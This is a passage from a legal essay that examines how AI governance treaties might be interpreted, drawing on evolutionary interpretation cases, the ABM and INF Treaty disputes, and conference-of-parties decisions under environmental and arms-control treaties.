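Evolutionary interpretation can reduce what a treaty achieves as well as extend it, because the evolving term may be in an exclusion. This happened in *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978). Greece had joined a 1928 treaty on settling disputes, with a reservation excluding disputes about its "territorial status" from the Court's jurisdiction. It later sued Turkey over the continental shelf, a legal concept that developed after Greece had made the reservation. The Court held that "territorial status" was a generic term whose meaning followed the evolution of the law, so the reservation covered the dispute and the Court could not hear the case. Similarly, if an AI treaty exempted "defensive research", the exemption could cover more activities as the technology developed.

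The World Trade Organization (WTO) decided the third case in 1998. The United States had banned imports of shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles to a comparable standard. To defend the ban, it relied on an exception in the 1947 trade rules for measures that conserve "exhaustible natural resources". India, Pakistan and Thailand replied that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals, and pointed to drafting records that mentioned manganese. The WTO Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, disagreed. Its first reason was that people can exhaust a living species even though it reproduces, as biologists know. This argument did not depend on any change in meaning. The Appellate Body added that an interpreter must read words written fifty years earlier "in the light of contemporary concerns" about the environment. It quoted the Namibia opinion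 and called "natural resources" a term that is not static "in its content or reference". This last phrase combines two things that the case involved, a word's meaning and the things the word applies to.

The Appellate Body had better evidence of what the parties wanted than the judges in 1971 did. The WTO's members had put "sustainable development" in the preamble of their 1994 agreement, so environmental protection was already one of their stated aims. The United States still lost the case, because of how it had applied the ban.

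A later WTO dispute is closer to AI because it concerned a change in technology. When China joined the organization in 2001, it made a commitment to foreign suppliers of "sound recording distribution services". IELP Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) reports that the United States said the commitment covered recorded music in physical or non-physical form, while China disputed that it extended to electronic delivery. China lost before a panel, and the Appellate Body largely upheld the panel in December 2009, according to the Taiwanese trade-law newsletter 經貿法訊 (2010). The Appellate Body considered "sound recording" and "distribution" generic enough that what they apply to can change over time. The commitment was only eight years old, so the second condition depends on how long the parties meant the treaty to last, and a term's meaning can change while the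 treaty is still new.

### Intention or purpose

Lawyers disagree about what justifies evolutionary interpretation. Some argue that judges are still carrying out the parties' original intention, because states that choose a broad word for a permanent treaty intend its meaning to change with events. Eirik Bjorge has defended this view in a book, arguing that interpreters who apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules are already looking for intention in an objective sense. Others appeal to the treaty's purpose, arguing that judges update its terms so that it can keep serving that purpose. Julian Arato treats evolutionary interpretation and subsequent practice as separate techniques with different consequences.

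The best evidence for the second view is a dispute between Belgium and the Netherlands over how an 1839 treaty applied to the reopening of a railway called the Iron Rhine. The tribunal acknowledged that no generic term was at issue, only "new technical developments relating to the operation and capacity of the railway". According to the summary at the head of the *Award in the Arbitration Regarding the Iron Rhine (“Ijzeren Rijn”) Railway* (2005), it nevertheless preferred an evolutionary reading. The International Law Commission explains that an important reason was to keep the cross-border arrangement viable and effective. This argument from purpose extended to technical rules that the 2009 test would not obviously cover.

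In its eighth conclusion, from 2018, the Commission stated that later agreements and practice "may assist in determining" whether the parties' "presumed intention" was to give a term a meaning that can evolve. It took no position on whether original or present meanings should generally prevail. It also explained that interpreters work out presumed intention from the text, context, purpose and other ordinary means of interpretation, rather than searching historical records for a separate intention.

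The International Law Commission kept the phrase, although some of its members disliked it. In that year's debate, Shinya Murase objected that it gave priority to original intent over other factors, and proposed a version that left intention out. Nilüfer Oral noted that readers could take the phrase to require proof that the parties had contemplated an evolving meaning, though she accepted that the Commission did not mean this.

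The two views will usually lead to the same result for a generic word, since judges infer intention partly from purpose. They lead to different results when the text is specific and no longer serves its purpose, which could happen to a compute threshold.

### The argument applied to three wordings

A government that wanted an AI treaty to cover a new kind of case would have to establish four premises:

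1. The disputed term is generic, and the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to change.
2. They made the treaty for a very long period or without an end date.
3. Nothing else in the treaty shows that they wanted a fixed meaning.
4. The meaning has in fact changed, and the term now covers the disputed case.

The first two are the Court's conditions. The third follows from its words "as a general rule", which leave room for exceptions. The fourth matters because the presumption allows a meaning to change, but someone still has to show that it has changed, and by how much.

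The second premise would probably hold whatever the wording, because states that feared an AI catastrophe would have little reason to let the treaty lapse. A right to withdraw would not necessarily defeat this premise, since the Appellate Body treated WTO members' commitments as continuing even though members can leave on six months' notice. The other premises depend heavily on the treaty's wording.

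**"Catastrophic harm"** is an extremely generic term, and nobody negotiating in the 2020s could claim to have expected ideas about AI harm to stay the same. The fourth premise is the difficult one. In the example of the country whose government can no longer overrule a company, the other parties could bring its system within the treaty only with evidence that "catastrophic harm" now commonly includes a loss of political control, such as national laws or other treaties that use the term in this way. A judge's own alarm would not be enough. The Court rejected Costa Rica's reading of "commerce" because it would have covered virtually all navigation and left the word with almost no effect. A reading that treats every serious harm from AI as catastrophic would fail for the same reason.

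**"A system capable of causing the death of 10,000 people".** The terms in this definition differ in how far their meaning can change. The figure is fixed, so a system that could kill at most 9,000 people is outside the definition, even if attitudes toward 9,000 deaths change. "Death" has hardly any room to change. "System" is generic, and could come to include ten thousand coordinated copies of a model if engineers and governments start to use the word that way. "Causing" might raise a dispute about a model that only gives instructions to a human killer, but that is a question of ordinary interpretation that a court could have faced on the day the treaty was signed.

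Under this wording, the agreement's coverage would grow mostly because more models became "capable", which would require no change in the word's meaning. A model that is harmless on its own may become capable of mass killing once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. As with the definition of marine pollution, the drafters would have set criteria that new facts would meet, and the main difficulty would be proving the capability.

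**"Trained with more than 10^26 operations"** fails the first premise. The Commission observes that the decisions that kept to an original meaning mostly concerned specific terms, such as place names and the "mouth" of a river. A number is more specific than any of these. "Operations" is the closest the phrase comes to a generic term. If developers moved to analogue chips, which calculate with continuous physical quantities, somebody would have to decide what counts as one operation, but the figure would still be 10^26.

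The Iron Rhine tribunal adapted old rules to a modern railway, but it did not replace one figure with another. Someone who put purpose first might still cite the award to argue that the 10^26 threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient, or else the treaty will stop working. But an interpreter who lowered the threshold would have no way to derive the new figure from the text, which gives no basis for choosing 5 × 10^25 over 2 × 10^25. Technical progress also narrows what the threshold catches, whereas it broadens the previous wording. Better training methods let more dangerous models fall below 10^26, while better tools make more systems "capable" of killing 10,000 people.

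The result is somewhat different when a treaty combines a numerical threshold with a general phrase. In the invented treaty, the threshold only creates a presumption, and the main rule still forbids deploying a system "capable of causing catastrophic harm". The meaning of that phrase can evolve even though the threshold is fixed.

### Dates, lists and short treaties

Drafters who want a term's meaning to change less can rebut the presumption in the third premise by writing that "catastrophic harm" has the meaning the parties gave it on the date of signature. This would fix only the meaning. A virus-designing system built fifteen years later would still be covered, because it causes catastrophic harm in the old sense. To exclude new systems as well, the parties would have to limit the treaty to systems that exist on a certain date, and such a treaty would soon be useless.

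Interpreters cannot add items to a closed list. If the treaty says that catastrophic harm "means" mass death from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, they cannot add the loss of political control. If it says "such as", the list contains only examples, which is how the law of the sea tribunal read the effects listed in the definition it was interpreting. The meaning of an item on a closed list can still expand. "Attacks on critical infrastructure", for example, would very likely come to include attacks on networks that nobody considers critical today.

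A short duration weakens the second premise. A treaty that expires after three years is not one of continuing duration, and its parties can update the words when they renegotiate. But the Court presumes an evolving meaning because the parties knew that the meaning was likely to change, and the vocabulary of AI can change noticeably within three years. A state could therefore try to prove from the text or the drafting records, without the presumption, that the parties intended the meaning to evolve. If the parties kept renewing the treaty unchanged, the state could also argue that they had adopted the current meaning each time. Both arguments are plausible, but neither follows directly from the 2009 judgment.

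An amendment procedure is weaker evidence. If the parties can change the figure in the annex by a simple vote, they presumably intended to update it that way when it became outdated. It doesn't follow that they wanted the meaning of the general terms in the main text to stay fixed, because treaties commonly contain both general terms and amendment procedures.

### Whose purposes?

The main objection is that judges can use this method to put their own purposes in place of the parties'. Nicaragua made a version of it when it argued that only the 1858 meaning was faithful to the drafters. The cases give the objection some support. In 2009 the Court said that parties who use generic terms must "necessarily" have been aware that meanings shift, but cited no evidence that the two governments had thought about it in 1858. In 1971 it deemed states to have accepted a principle that many of them would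 have refused. The "contemporary concerns of the community of nations" in the shrimp case are not, on their face, the intentions of anybody who signed the 1947 text. A judge who is frightened of AI could attribute that fear to the parties in much the same way. (A related complaint, that a state should not be bound by what it never accepted, would arise even if the judges were scrupulous.)

The usual reply is that fixing a term's meaning also assumes something about what the parties intended, and often something less likely. States that wanted to restrict only the dangers they knew about could have listed them. If they wrote "catastrophic harm" in a treaty without an end date, a judge who limits the phrase to the dangers feared when it was signed is not being more faithful to them. Letting a term's meaning change also has limits that outsiders can check. The Commission found that the International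 Court of Justice has stayed within the possible meaning of the text when it has used this method. In Costa Rica's case, the Court allowed tourist boats but not police boats. Other courts also rely on outside evidence. For example, the European Court of Human Rights, which is known for updating its convention, regularly supports such decisions with a detailed account of what states have been doing.

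This reply works well for the wording about 10,000 deaths, which leaves judges little to invent, but less well for "catastrophic harm". That phrase could mean so many things that requiring judges to stay within its possible meanings hardly constrains them, and the parties to an AI treaty might disagree sharply about which harms it covers. A court would then have to rely almost entirely on evidence of present usage, and if it cannot point to any, it should keep to the narrower meaning.

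In the San Juan case, Judge Leonid Skotnikov disagreed with the majority's reasoning but reached the same result without the presumption. He relied on the fact that Costa Rica had run tourist trips on the river for at least a decade and Nicaragua had never protested. This approach gives judges less discretion, but in an AI treaty it would fail as soon as the company's home state objected.

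## Each state reading the treaty for itself

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, each state determines its own legal position towards other states, as arbitrators put it in a 1978 dispute between France and the United States over air services. The state must still interpret the treaty in good faith, and its reading may be wrong. But that reading does not bind the other parties, and nobody has the authority to overrule it. (Some treaties also let a state judge its own security interests, though courts have limited how far that goes.)

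Koplow's *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (1989) describes a dispute over the 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted "heavy" missiles. The American delegation wanted to set the limit at a volume of 70 cubic metres. The Soviets refused to define the word, so the Americans issued their own definition. The Soviets then tested the SS-19, which was larger than their previous light missile but lighter than any existing heavy one. The Americans complained, but eventually acknowledged that the SS-19 broke no rule, because the Soviets had never accepted the American definition. Similarly, a government that publishes its own definition of "system" when it signs an AI treaty puts its position on record, but the other parties don't have to follow that definition.

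### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The same two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. If either side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would probably build more missiles to get through its defenses, so both promised not to defend their whole territory. Four provisions mattered in the later dispute. The first three are in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), and the fourth is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

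- Article II defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article III bans deployment except at two sites on land, which the parties later reduced to one.
- Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
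- Agreed Statement D deals with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created them, "specific limitations" would be subject to discussion in a joint commission and to agreement under the treaty's amendment article. The statement's declared purpose was to protect the ban on deployment in Article III.

For thirteen years, American governments read Article V as covering space-based weapons of every kind. On that reading, Statement D applied only to fixed, land-based lasers and similar devices, which either side could develop and test but could not deploy until the two had agreed on limits.

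In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme of research on defences, some of them space-based, against nuclear missiles. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed testing and development of systems using new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed". Under this reading, Article II covers only the three components of 1972, and Article V bans only those components from space. Anything newer falls under Statement D, which restricts deployment but not testing.

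The administration's reading became known as the "broad" interpretation because it gave the United States more freedom, though it narrowed the treaty's limits. In the cases on "commerce" and marine pollution, old terms came to cover new circumstances, whereas here a government used new technology as a reason to exclude weapons from a treaty.

### Text and negotiating record

The best textual argument for the traditional reading is the word "currently". Article II defines a system by its function, and "currently" suggests that its list only describes what such systems consisted of in 1972. Supporters of the broad reading could reply that if Article II already covered every future system, the drafters hardly needed Statement D. But the statement still had a use on the traditional reading, since the parties had to decide how to treat fixed land-based lasers. The broad reading also has the odd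 result of banning tests of an ordinary interceptor missile in space while allowing tests of an orbiting laser built for the same job.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, relied heavily on the negotiating record. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, described that record in a memorandum the day after McFarlane's announcement. Nitze wrote in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviets had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. If so, the United States had spent thirteen years observing a ban the Soviets had never accepted.

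Most senior members of the American delegation remembered it differently. Koplow reports that Nitze was the only former negotiator to endorse the new reading. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the classified documents and concluded that they supported the traditional one. The Soviets also insisted that the treaty banned these tests. According to Biden and Ritch's *The Treaty Power*, the chief of the Soviet general staff called the new reading a "deliberate deceit". Sofaer answered that the Soviets had made few statements on the subject until SDI gave them a reason to. That is a fair point about their motives, but it doesn't help much when both parties have stated the same reading and one wants to abandon it. Biden and Ritch add that a government's internal memoranda have almost no standing in international law, because they cannot show what the other side agreed to.

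Nitze also saw a tactical risk. The United States was accusing the Soviets of breaching the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviets cited an exception for radars that track objects in space, and the American reply depended on reading that exception in light of the treaty as a whole. If Washington now read Statement D in isolation, Moscow could do the same with the exception. Any state that interprets a treaty for itself risks other parties using its methods against it.

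Even the broad reading left hard classification decisions. The Pentagon wanted to test a space-based interceptor that would destroy a missile by colliding with it. The interceptor was plainly a missile, but it homed in on its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. Did that make it a system based on "other physical principles"? By January 1988 American officials had given several answers, which Sofaer, in *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs*, listed for the secretary of state:

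- The SDI office thought that all such interceptors qualified, wherever they were based.
- The office's director, General James Abrahamson, had testified that the space-based version qualified but the ground-based one did not.
- Nitze thought that a missile was a missile.
- Sofaer himself was undecided on at least one major issue.

Nitze had proposed a good test the year before in *Broad Interpretation*. He imagined the Soviets putting a new guidance system in the interceptors around Moscow and then claiming that the treaty's main limits no longer applied to them. He thought the claim would defy common sense. The two governments had discussed such hybrids in their joint commission in 1977, but the United States had decided not to press for an answer.

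### The Senate's condition

Reagan never put the broad reading into practice. Five days after McFarlane's announcement, the White House's secret directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) called this reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the traditional limits. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reports that European allies had objected and that Secretary of State George Shultz announced the same policy in public. The administration therefore claimed the right to apply the broad reading but chose not to use it for the time being.

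Congress made that choice harder to reverse. Its defence legislation for 1988 and 1989 allowed money only for SDI tests that the administration had already announced, all of which complied with the traditional reading.

There was also a constitutional dispute over whether explanations given to the Senate bind a president. A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and officials explain the text to senators beforehand. In March 1987 Sofaer told a hearing that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, whatever explanations it has received. He later accepted that an explanation could bind a president, but only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it. Biden and Ritch objected that these conditions were almost impossible to prove. Senators rarely debate a point on which everyone agrees, so the least controversial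 parts of a treaty would be the easiest to reinterpret.

The Senate answered when it considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan had signed with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987. It consented in May 1988, by 93 votes to 5, on the condition that the United States interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate understood it at the time, based on the text and on what the executive had told the Senate about its meaning. A president could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passed a statute.

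Joseph Biden sponsored the condition and John Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, so their account of it is partisan. Sofaer's side reasonably worried about "two treaties." If officials told the Senate that a treaty was stricter than what the other party had agreed to, the United States would have to observe limits that its rival could ignore. Biden and Ritch reply that Sofaer never found a real example, and that a president in that position could renegotiate or withdraw.

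The condition works only within American law. It gave the Soviet Union no right to enforce the Senate's understanding, and the Senate did not intend to convey the condition's terms officially to Moscow. If a president and Congress agree on a self-serving reading, they can adopt it by statute.

The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. It also promised to define the boundary between ABM systems and defences against shorter-range missiles by agreement, "not unilaterally", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994). The agreements that the United States and Russia signed in 1997 only partly achieved this. They cleared systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second, as long as neither side tested them against long-range targets. For faster interceptors, each country still had to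 "determine for itself" whether it was complying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The agreements never entered into force. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001 and left six months later.

### New kinds of arms and armed drones

Under both readings, Statement D barred each side from deploying a new kind of defence until the two had agreed on limits. If the talks failed, the weapon could not go beyond testing. Two other arms treaties had weaker rules.

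New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side's long-range nuclear weapons. Article V let either party raise a question about a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm in a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The parties then had to consider the question there, but the article did not require either of them to delay the weapon or count it toward the limits in the meantime.

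In 2018 Russia presented several new weapons. It accepted that New START covered two of them, a heavy missile and a glide vehicle carried by a missile. Two others, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, fit none of the treaty's existing categories. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in February 2019 that the two countries should expand the treaty to count the new kinds, according to Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The report also says that two other officials testified in May that Russia was developing arms that would fall outside the treaty. The two countries did not expand it, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* notes that bringing the treaty back into full operation would have let Washington raise the new weapons again. The treaty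 expired in February 2026 with the question of whether it should cover them still open.

Giving the commission more power would have drawn a different objection. New START let the commission approve measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", and Goldsmith and Rabkin complained that the two governments could use this to change American obligations without Senate approval. Acton and Vaddi suggest avoiding part of the problem by having the parties to a later treaty agree in advance that one foreseeable weapon, a sea-launched, long-range nuclear glide missile, is a new kind of arm that counts. This works only for weapons that somebody has already thought of.

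Russia and the United States disagreed over whether the INF Treaty covered armed drones. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Armed drones fit this definition fairly well, and Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty by flying them. The United States replied that drones are reusable aircraft, unlike missiles, which fly only once. Both positions were reasonable. The literal definition supported Russia, but few people in 1987 would have called a reusable aircraft a missile.

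If either party to the INF Treaty asked, the two had to meet in a Special Verification Commission to resolve questions about compliance. No one else could decide for them, and the United States did not have to ground its drones while they talked. Russia also had to present its objection to the drones as an accusation of breach, whereas under New START a party could ask about a new weapon without accusing the other. New START's procedure may have made discussion easier, but it produced no more agreement. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 over a Russian cruise missile, leaving the dispute over drones unresolved.

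### A compute cap with nobody to interpret it

Some proposals for AI would leave interpretation to the parties in much the same way. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above a threshold of 10^24 operations. If two parties disagree about its interpretation or application, Article XII requires them to consult and to settle the matter by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice". They could choose a court, but only if both wanted one. (A 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would set up standing bodies instead.)

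The model in the invented case took 6 × 10^25 operations, sixty times Miotti's threshold, so the draft would seem to ban it however "system" is defined. But the draft defines operations as 32-bit operations, and developers now do much of their training with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The company's home state could argue that most of the 6 × 10^25 operations don't count. The other parties would reply that the draft treats computing power as a proxy for capability, and that using lower-precision numbers does not make a model safe. They would probably have the better argument from purpose, but the home state, unlike the Reagan administration, would have a literal definition on its side.

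Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. An international agency would eventually adjust it, though at first the parties promise only to negotiate about creating one. Changing the threshold would not settle what "operations" means, and Article XII does not require a party to stop a disputed activity during consultations.

If the invented treaty, with its threshold of 10^26, included Article XII, the home state could declare that "system" means a single model, and the other state could ask for consultations. The home state could then hear the other state out and repeat its position while the ten thousand copies kept running. As long as it negotiated in good faith, it would comply with the article.

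The other state could retaliate. The 1978 arbitrators accepted that the United States could take proportionate measures against French airlines, and a government might similarly restrict the AI company's sales. The other state could also adopt the home state's reading and let its own companies run groups of copies. Such reciprocity puts pressure on both sides to settle a dispute over air routes, but under a treaty against catastrophe it increases the danger that the treaty is meant to prevent.

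### Why states accept it, and what it costs

The main argument for self-interpretation is that powerful states will sign treaties on these terms. A government that sees AI as vital to its security gives up little if no outsider can tell it what the treaty means. Washington and Moscow relied on consultation in all three of the arms treaties discussed here, and the United States and China might accept the same arrangement for AI even if they would refuse a court. A treaty without a judge can still do some good; the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. States also sometimes abandon self-serving readings, as the Soviet government did in 1989 when it admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar had broken the treaty.

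One objection is that the state offering a narrow reading is usually the one that gains from it. Two years after starting a programme that might need tests in space, the United States claimed that the ABM Treaty permitted them. A state that is home to a leading AI company would have a similar incentive, and would also control much of the evidence about what the company's systems can do.

The restraints that worked in the 1980s would be weaker for AI. SDI depended on public money, so Congress could stop the disputed tests by refusing to pay for them. A legislature can't stop a private company's deployment that way and would have to pass a law against it. Congress also had time to act, because more than two years passed between McFarlane's announcement and the limit on funding, and SDI was still mostly research. But the company in the invented case could start its ten thousand copies in an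 afternoon.

Drafters could borrow the stronger rule from Statement D and bar any new kind of deployment until the parties agree on it. Deadlock would then hurt the state that wants to deploy, giving it a reason to negotiate seriously. But a rival could block a harmless product by withholding agreement. The home state could also avoid the rule by denying that its company's deployment was new, and with nobody else to decide, each state would again be reading the treaty for itself.

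## Decisions by a conference of the parties

Under the arms treaties in the last section, both governments had to agree before anything was decided. Many treaties with more members let the conference of the parties decide by majority. Whether such a decision settles a scope dispute depends on the powers the treaty gives the conference and on how many parties accept the result.

The classic argument for giving a conference the final say on interpretation dates from 1923. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, was advising on a disputed border between Poland and Czechoslovakia near the village of Jaworzina. The court described it as an established principle that only a person or body that "has power to modify or suppress" a rule can interpret it authoritatively. Such a body could get any result it wanted by rewriting the rule, so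 there is little point in denying it the smaller power to explain what the rule means. If other bodies could issue binding interpretations, they could use them to make amendments they had no power to make.

Suppose the conference under the invented AI treaty can change the figure in the annex by a three-fourths vote, while a change to the main text needs every party's ratification. On the 1923 principle, the conference could rule on what "operations" means in the annex, but not on what "system" means in the main text, because only the parties acting together can change that text. Even if every party attends the conference, a majority vote there is not an agreement among all of them.

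### When a decision counts as agreement

Under the International Law Commission's eleventh conclusion, the effect of a conference's decision depends first on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. If neither gives the decision special force, it can still be a subsequent agreement, or give rise to practice that establishes one, insofar as it "expresses agreement in substance between the parties" about the treaty's meaning. The decision's title and the procedure for adopting it don't determine whether it expresses such agreement.

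Conferences usually try to decide by consensus, meaning they adopt a text without a vote because nobody formally objects. A government may choose not to object because it finds the text acceptable, or because it wants other delegations' help on something else. In 2002, at the request of the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the UN's chief lawyer advised that a state can join a consensus and still declare that it does not accept the text. The convention's conference had just adopted guidelines on invasive species, although Australia had formally objected and insisted that its objection stood. It is debatable whether that was a consensus, but Australia plainly disagreed, so the guidelines could not be an authentic interpretation of the convention.

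A unanimous vote in which every party takes part would easily meet the test if the decision is about what the treaty means, but many decisions are not. In 2010, for example, the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention approved a list of ways to pay for regulating the contents of cigarettes, such as licence fees and special taxes. No party has to use any of them. The Commission still thinks the parties implicitly agreed that the options are compatible with the convention.

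In 2011, the conference of the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste openly interpreted the convention's rule on when amendments take effect. An amendment takes effect once three-fourths of the parties "who accepted" it have ratified, but it was unclear whether this meant three-fourths of the current parties or of the parties at the time of adoption. The difference mattered because many states had joined since 1995, when the conference adopted an amendment banning waste exports from richer to poorer countries. After debating whether settling the question required a formal amendment, the conference decided by consensus to count only the parties at the time of adoption. Many delegations called the conference the "ultimate authority" on the convention's meaning. Japan stated for the record that it preferred the other method in general and accepted this one "only in this particular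 instance", so a lawyer could not safely rely on its agreement for the next amendment. The ban took effect in 2019.

Parties can also make exceptions to an interpretation when they adopt it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with any "State not party to this Protocol". In 2003 its parties decided that, for one group of chemicals, this included states that had not accepted two later amendments. Recognising that the timing was awkward, they exempted states that promised by the following March to ratify the amendments and showed that they were otherwise complying. An AI conference that decided "system" had always included coordinated copies might want a similar grace period, since companies running such copies would otherwise be out of compliance immediately.

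How governments apply the treaty after a conference decision is also evidence of whether they agreed on what the treaty means. If they go on applying it in conflicting ways, they may never have regarded the decision as an agreement. If they did agree, one government can't later abandon the shared interpretation on its own. The Commission reasons that good faith protects the expectations a shared interpretation creates, although the parties can replace it together.

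The International Court of Justice took the same approach in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It said that conference decisions can create binding obligations if the treaty provides for it, and can otherwise be subsequent agreements if they express agreement in substance. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold global warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary goal because it counted conference decisions in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023 as subsequent agreements.

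Those decisions had a considerable effect without amending the agreement, but both figures were already in its text, and the decisions only showed which one the parties now put first. The annex to the invented treaty contains a single figure, 10^26, so a conference would have no second figure to give priority to. If the drafters had written that the parties would control training above 10^26 operations and "pursue efforts" to control it above 10^25, later conferences could do much more by interpretation.

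### Iron in the ocean

In 2007 the company Planktos proposed to spread iron in the ocean. Iron feeds plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. Two treaties, the London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol, restrict "dumping", or the deliberate disposal of wastes or other matter at sea. Both exempt the placement of matter "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", unless it is contrary to the treaty's aims. Planktos wanted to spread the iron to grow plankton, not to get rid of it, so it had a respectable argument that this was not dumping.

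*Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that serves as the treaties' secretariat, recounts what happened next. In June 2007 the treaties' scientific groups issued a "Statement of Concern". The parties endorsed it that November and agreed that their work included ocean fertilisation. On 31 October 2008 they adopted a resolution that ocean fertilisation falls within the scope of both treaties. The resolution treats legitimate scientific research as exempt placement and all other fertilisation as contrary to the treaties' aims, at least given what was known at the time. The parties had therefore settled what the exemption meant and how it applied to a new activity within about sixteen months of the scientists' warning.

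The resolution's legal status is less clear. The parties' Intersessional Technical Working Group on Ocean Fertilization called it "non-binding". In 2011 the parties asked the IMO's lawyers whether adopting an interpretive resolution would require consensus. The lawyers replied that such a resolution could be a subsequent agreement, but that even consensus would not make it binding on all parties. The International Law Commission found a mistake in their reasoning but endorsed their conclusion. So if the parties accepted the 2008 resolution's interpretation in substance, it has the weight of a subsequent agreement, but no more. A later resolution helps to show that they did accept it, because it recalls that the parties "agreed" in 2008 that the treaties cover ocean fertilisation.

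In 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would add binding rules on marine geoengineering. Two-thirds of them must accept it before it takes effect, and at the end of 2024 it was still not in force. The amendment adds a permit system and can reach other techniques, which the 2008 resolution did not do. That is the best reply to an opponent of the 2008 reading, who could ask why the parties would amend a treaty that already covered the activity. Meanwhile the parties have kept working with resolutions. The Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering (2024) drafted one that covers marine geoengineering more broadly and begins by recalling the 2008 resolution.

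An earlier episode under the London Convention went more smoothly. In 1990 the parties resolved that the convention was the right place to deal with ships burying low-level radioactive waste beneath the seabed, which two scholars have described as effectively expanding the definition of "dumping". Three years later the parties built on the resolution by amending an annex to ban the dumping of radioactive waste. The Commission reads the amendment as confirmation that the resolution contained a subsequent agreement. A conference of the parties to an AI agreement could also issue an interpretation first and follow it with an amendment, though it would be unwise to count on the amendment being adopted.

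### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no organisation or court of its own. Its parties meet about every five years to review it, and since the 1980s they have recorded at those meetings, by consensus, what they take the convention to mean. The convention's small support unit calls these statements "additional understandings and agreements".

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of any origin, however people produce them, unless a peaceful purpose justifies their type and quantity. Genetic engineering was just beginning in 1972, when the convention was opened for signature. In 1986 the parties declared that the convention applies to all natural or artificially created agents, and in 1996 they added that Article I applies to developments in genetic engineering and the study of genomes. The text already covered these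 cases, so the main benefit of the declarations was that no government could later claim that an engineered virus was outside the convention without contradicting its own delegation.

In their 1991 understanding, the parties went slightly further and specified that Article I covers agents harmful to "plants and animals, as well as humans". The International Law Commission cites this understanding as an example of a conference decision that can embody a subsequent agreement.

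The hardest case was whether the Biological Weapons Convention bans the use of biological weapons. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, but does not mention use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited use, though a number of states had attached reservations to it. In 1996 Iran proposed amending the convention to prohibit use explicitly. The conference instead declared that any use of biological agents for non-peaceful purposes is "effectively" a violation of Article I. This is a sensible reading, because a state can't use a weapon that it never acquired or retained. It also avoided an amendment, which would have left parties with different duties if some had not ratified it.

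A single government can block this method. The 2022 review conference could not agree on the article-by-article declaration that normally records new understandings, so it added none, though the older ones remain. An AI agreement could reasonably combine a broad definition with a regular conference to confirm that it covers the latest techniques. But five years between conferences would be far too long, and the definition would have to work without that confirmation whenever a conference failed.

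### A vote over objections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of a treaty whose conference voted on a question of scope. It bans toxic chemicals as weapons but permits them for certain purposes, including "law enforcement". In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling it with a sedative aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl. More than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether police could lawfully use chemicals of this kind, which act on the central nervous system.

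On 1 December 2021 the convention's conference adopted an understanding that using such chemicals in aerosol form is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Under the convention, the conference should seek consensus on matters of substance but, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Abstentions don't count, so the proposal needed 64 of the 95 votes cast. But the 85 parties that voted in favour were only 44% of the convention's 193.

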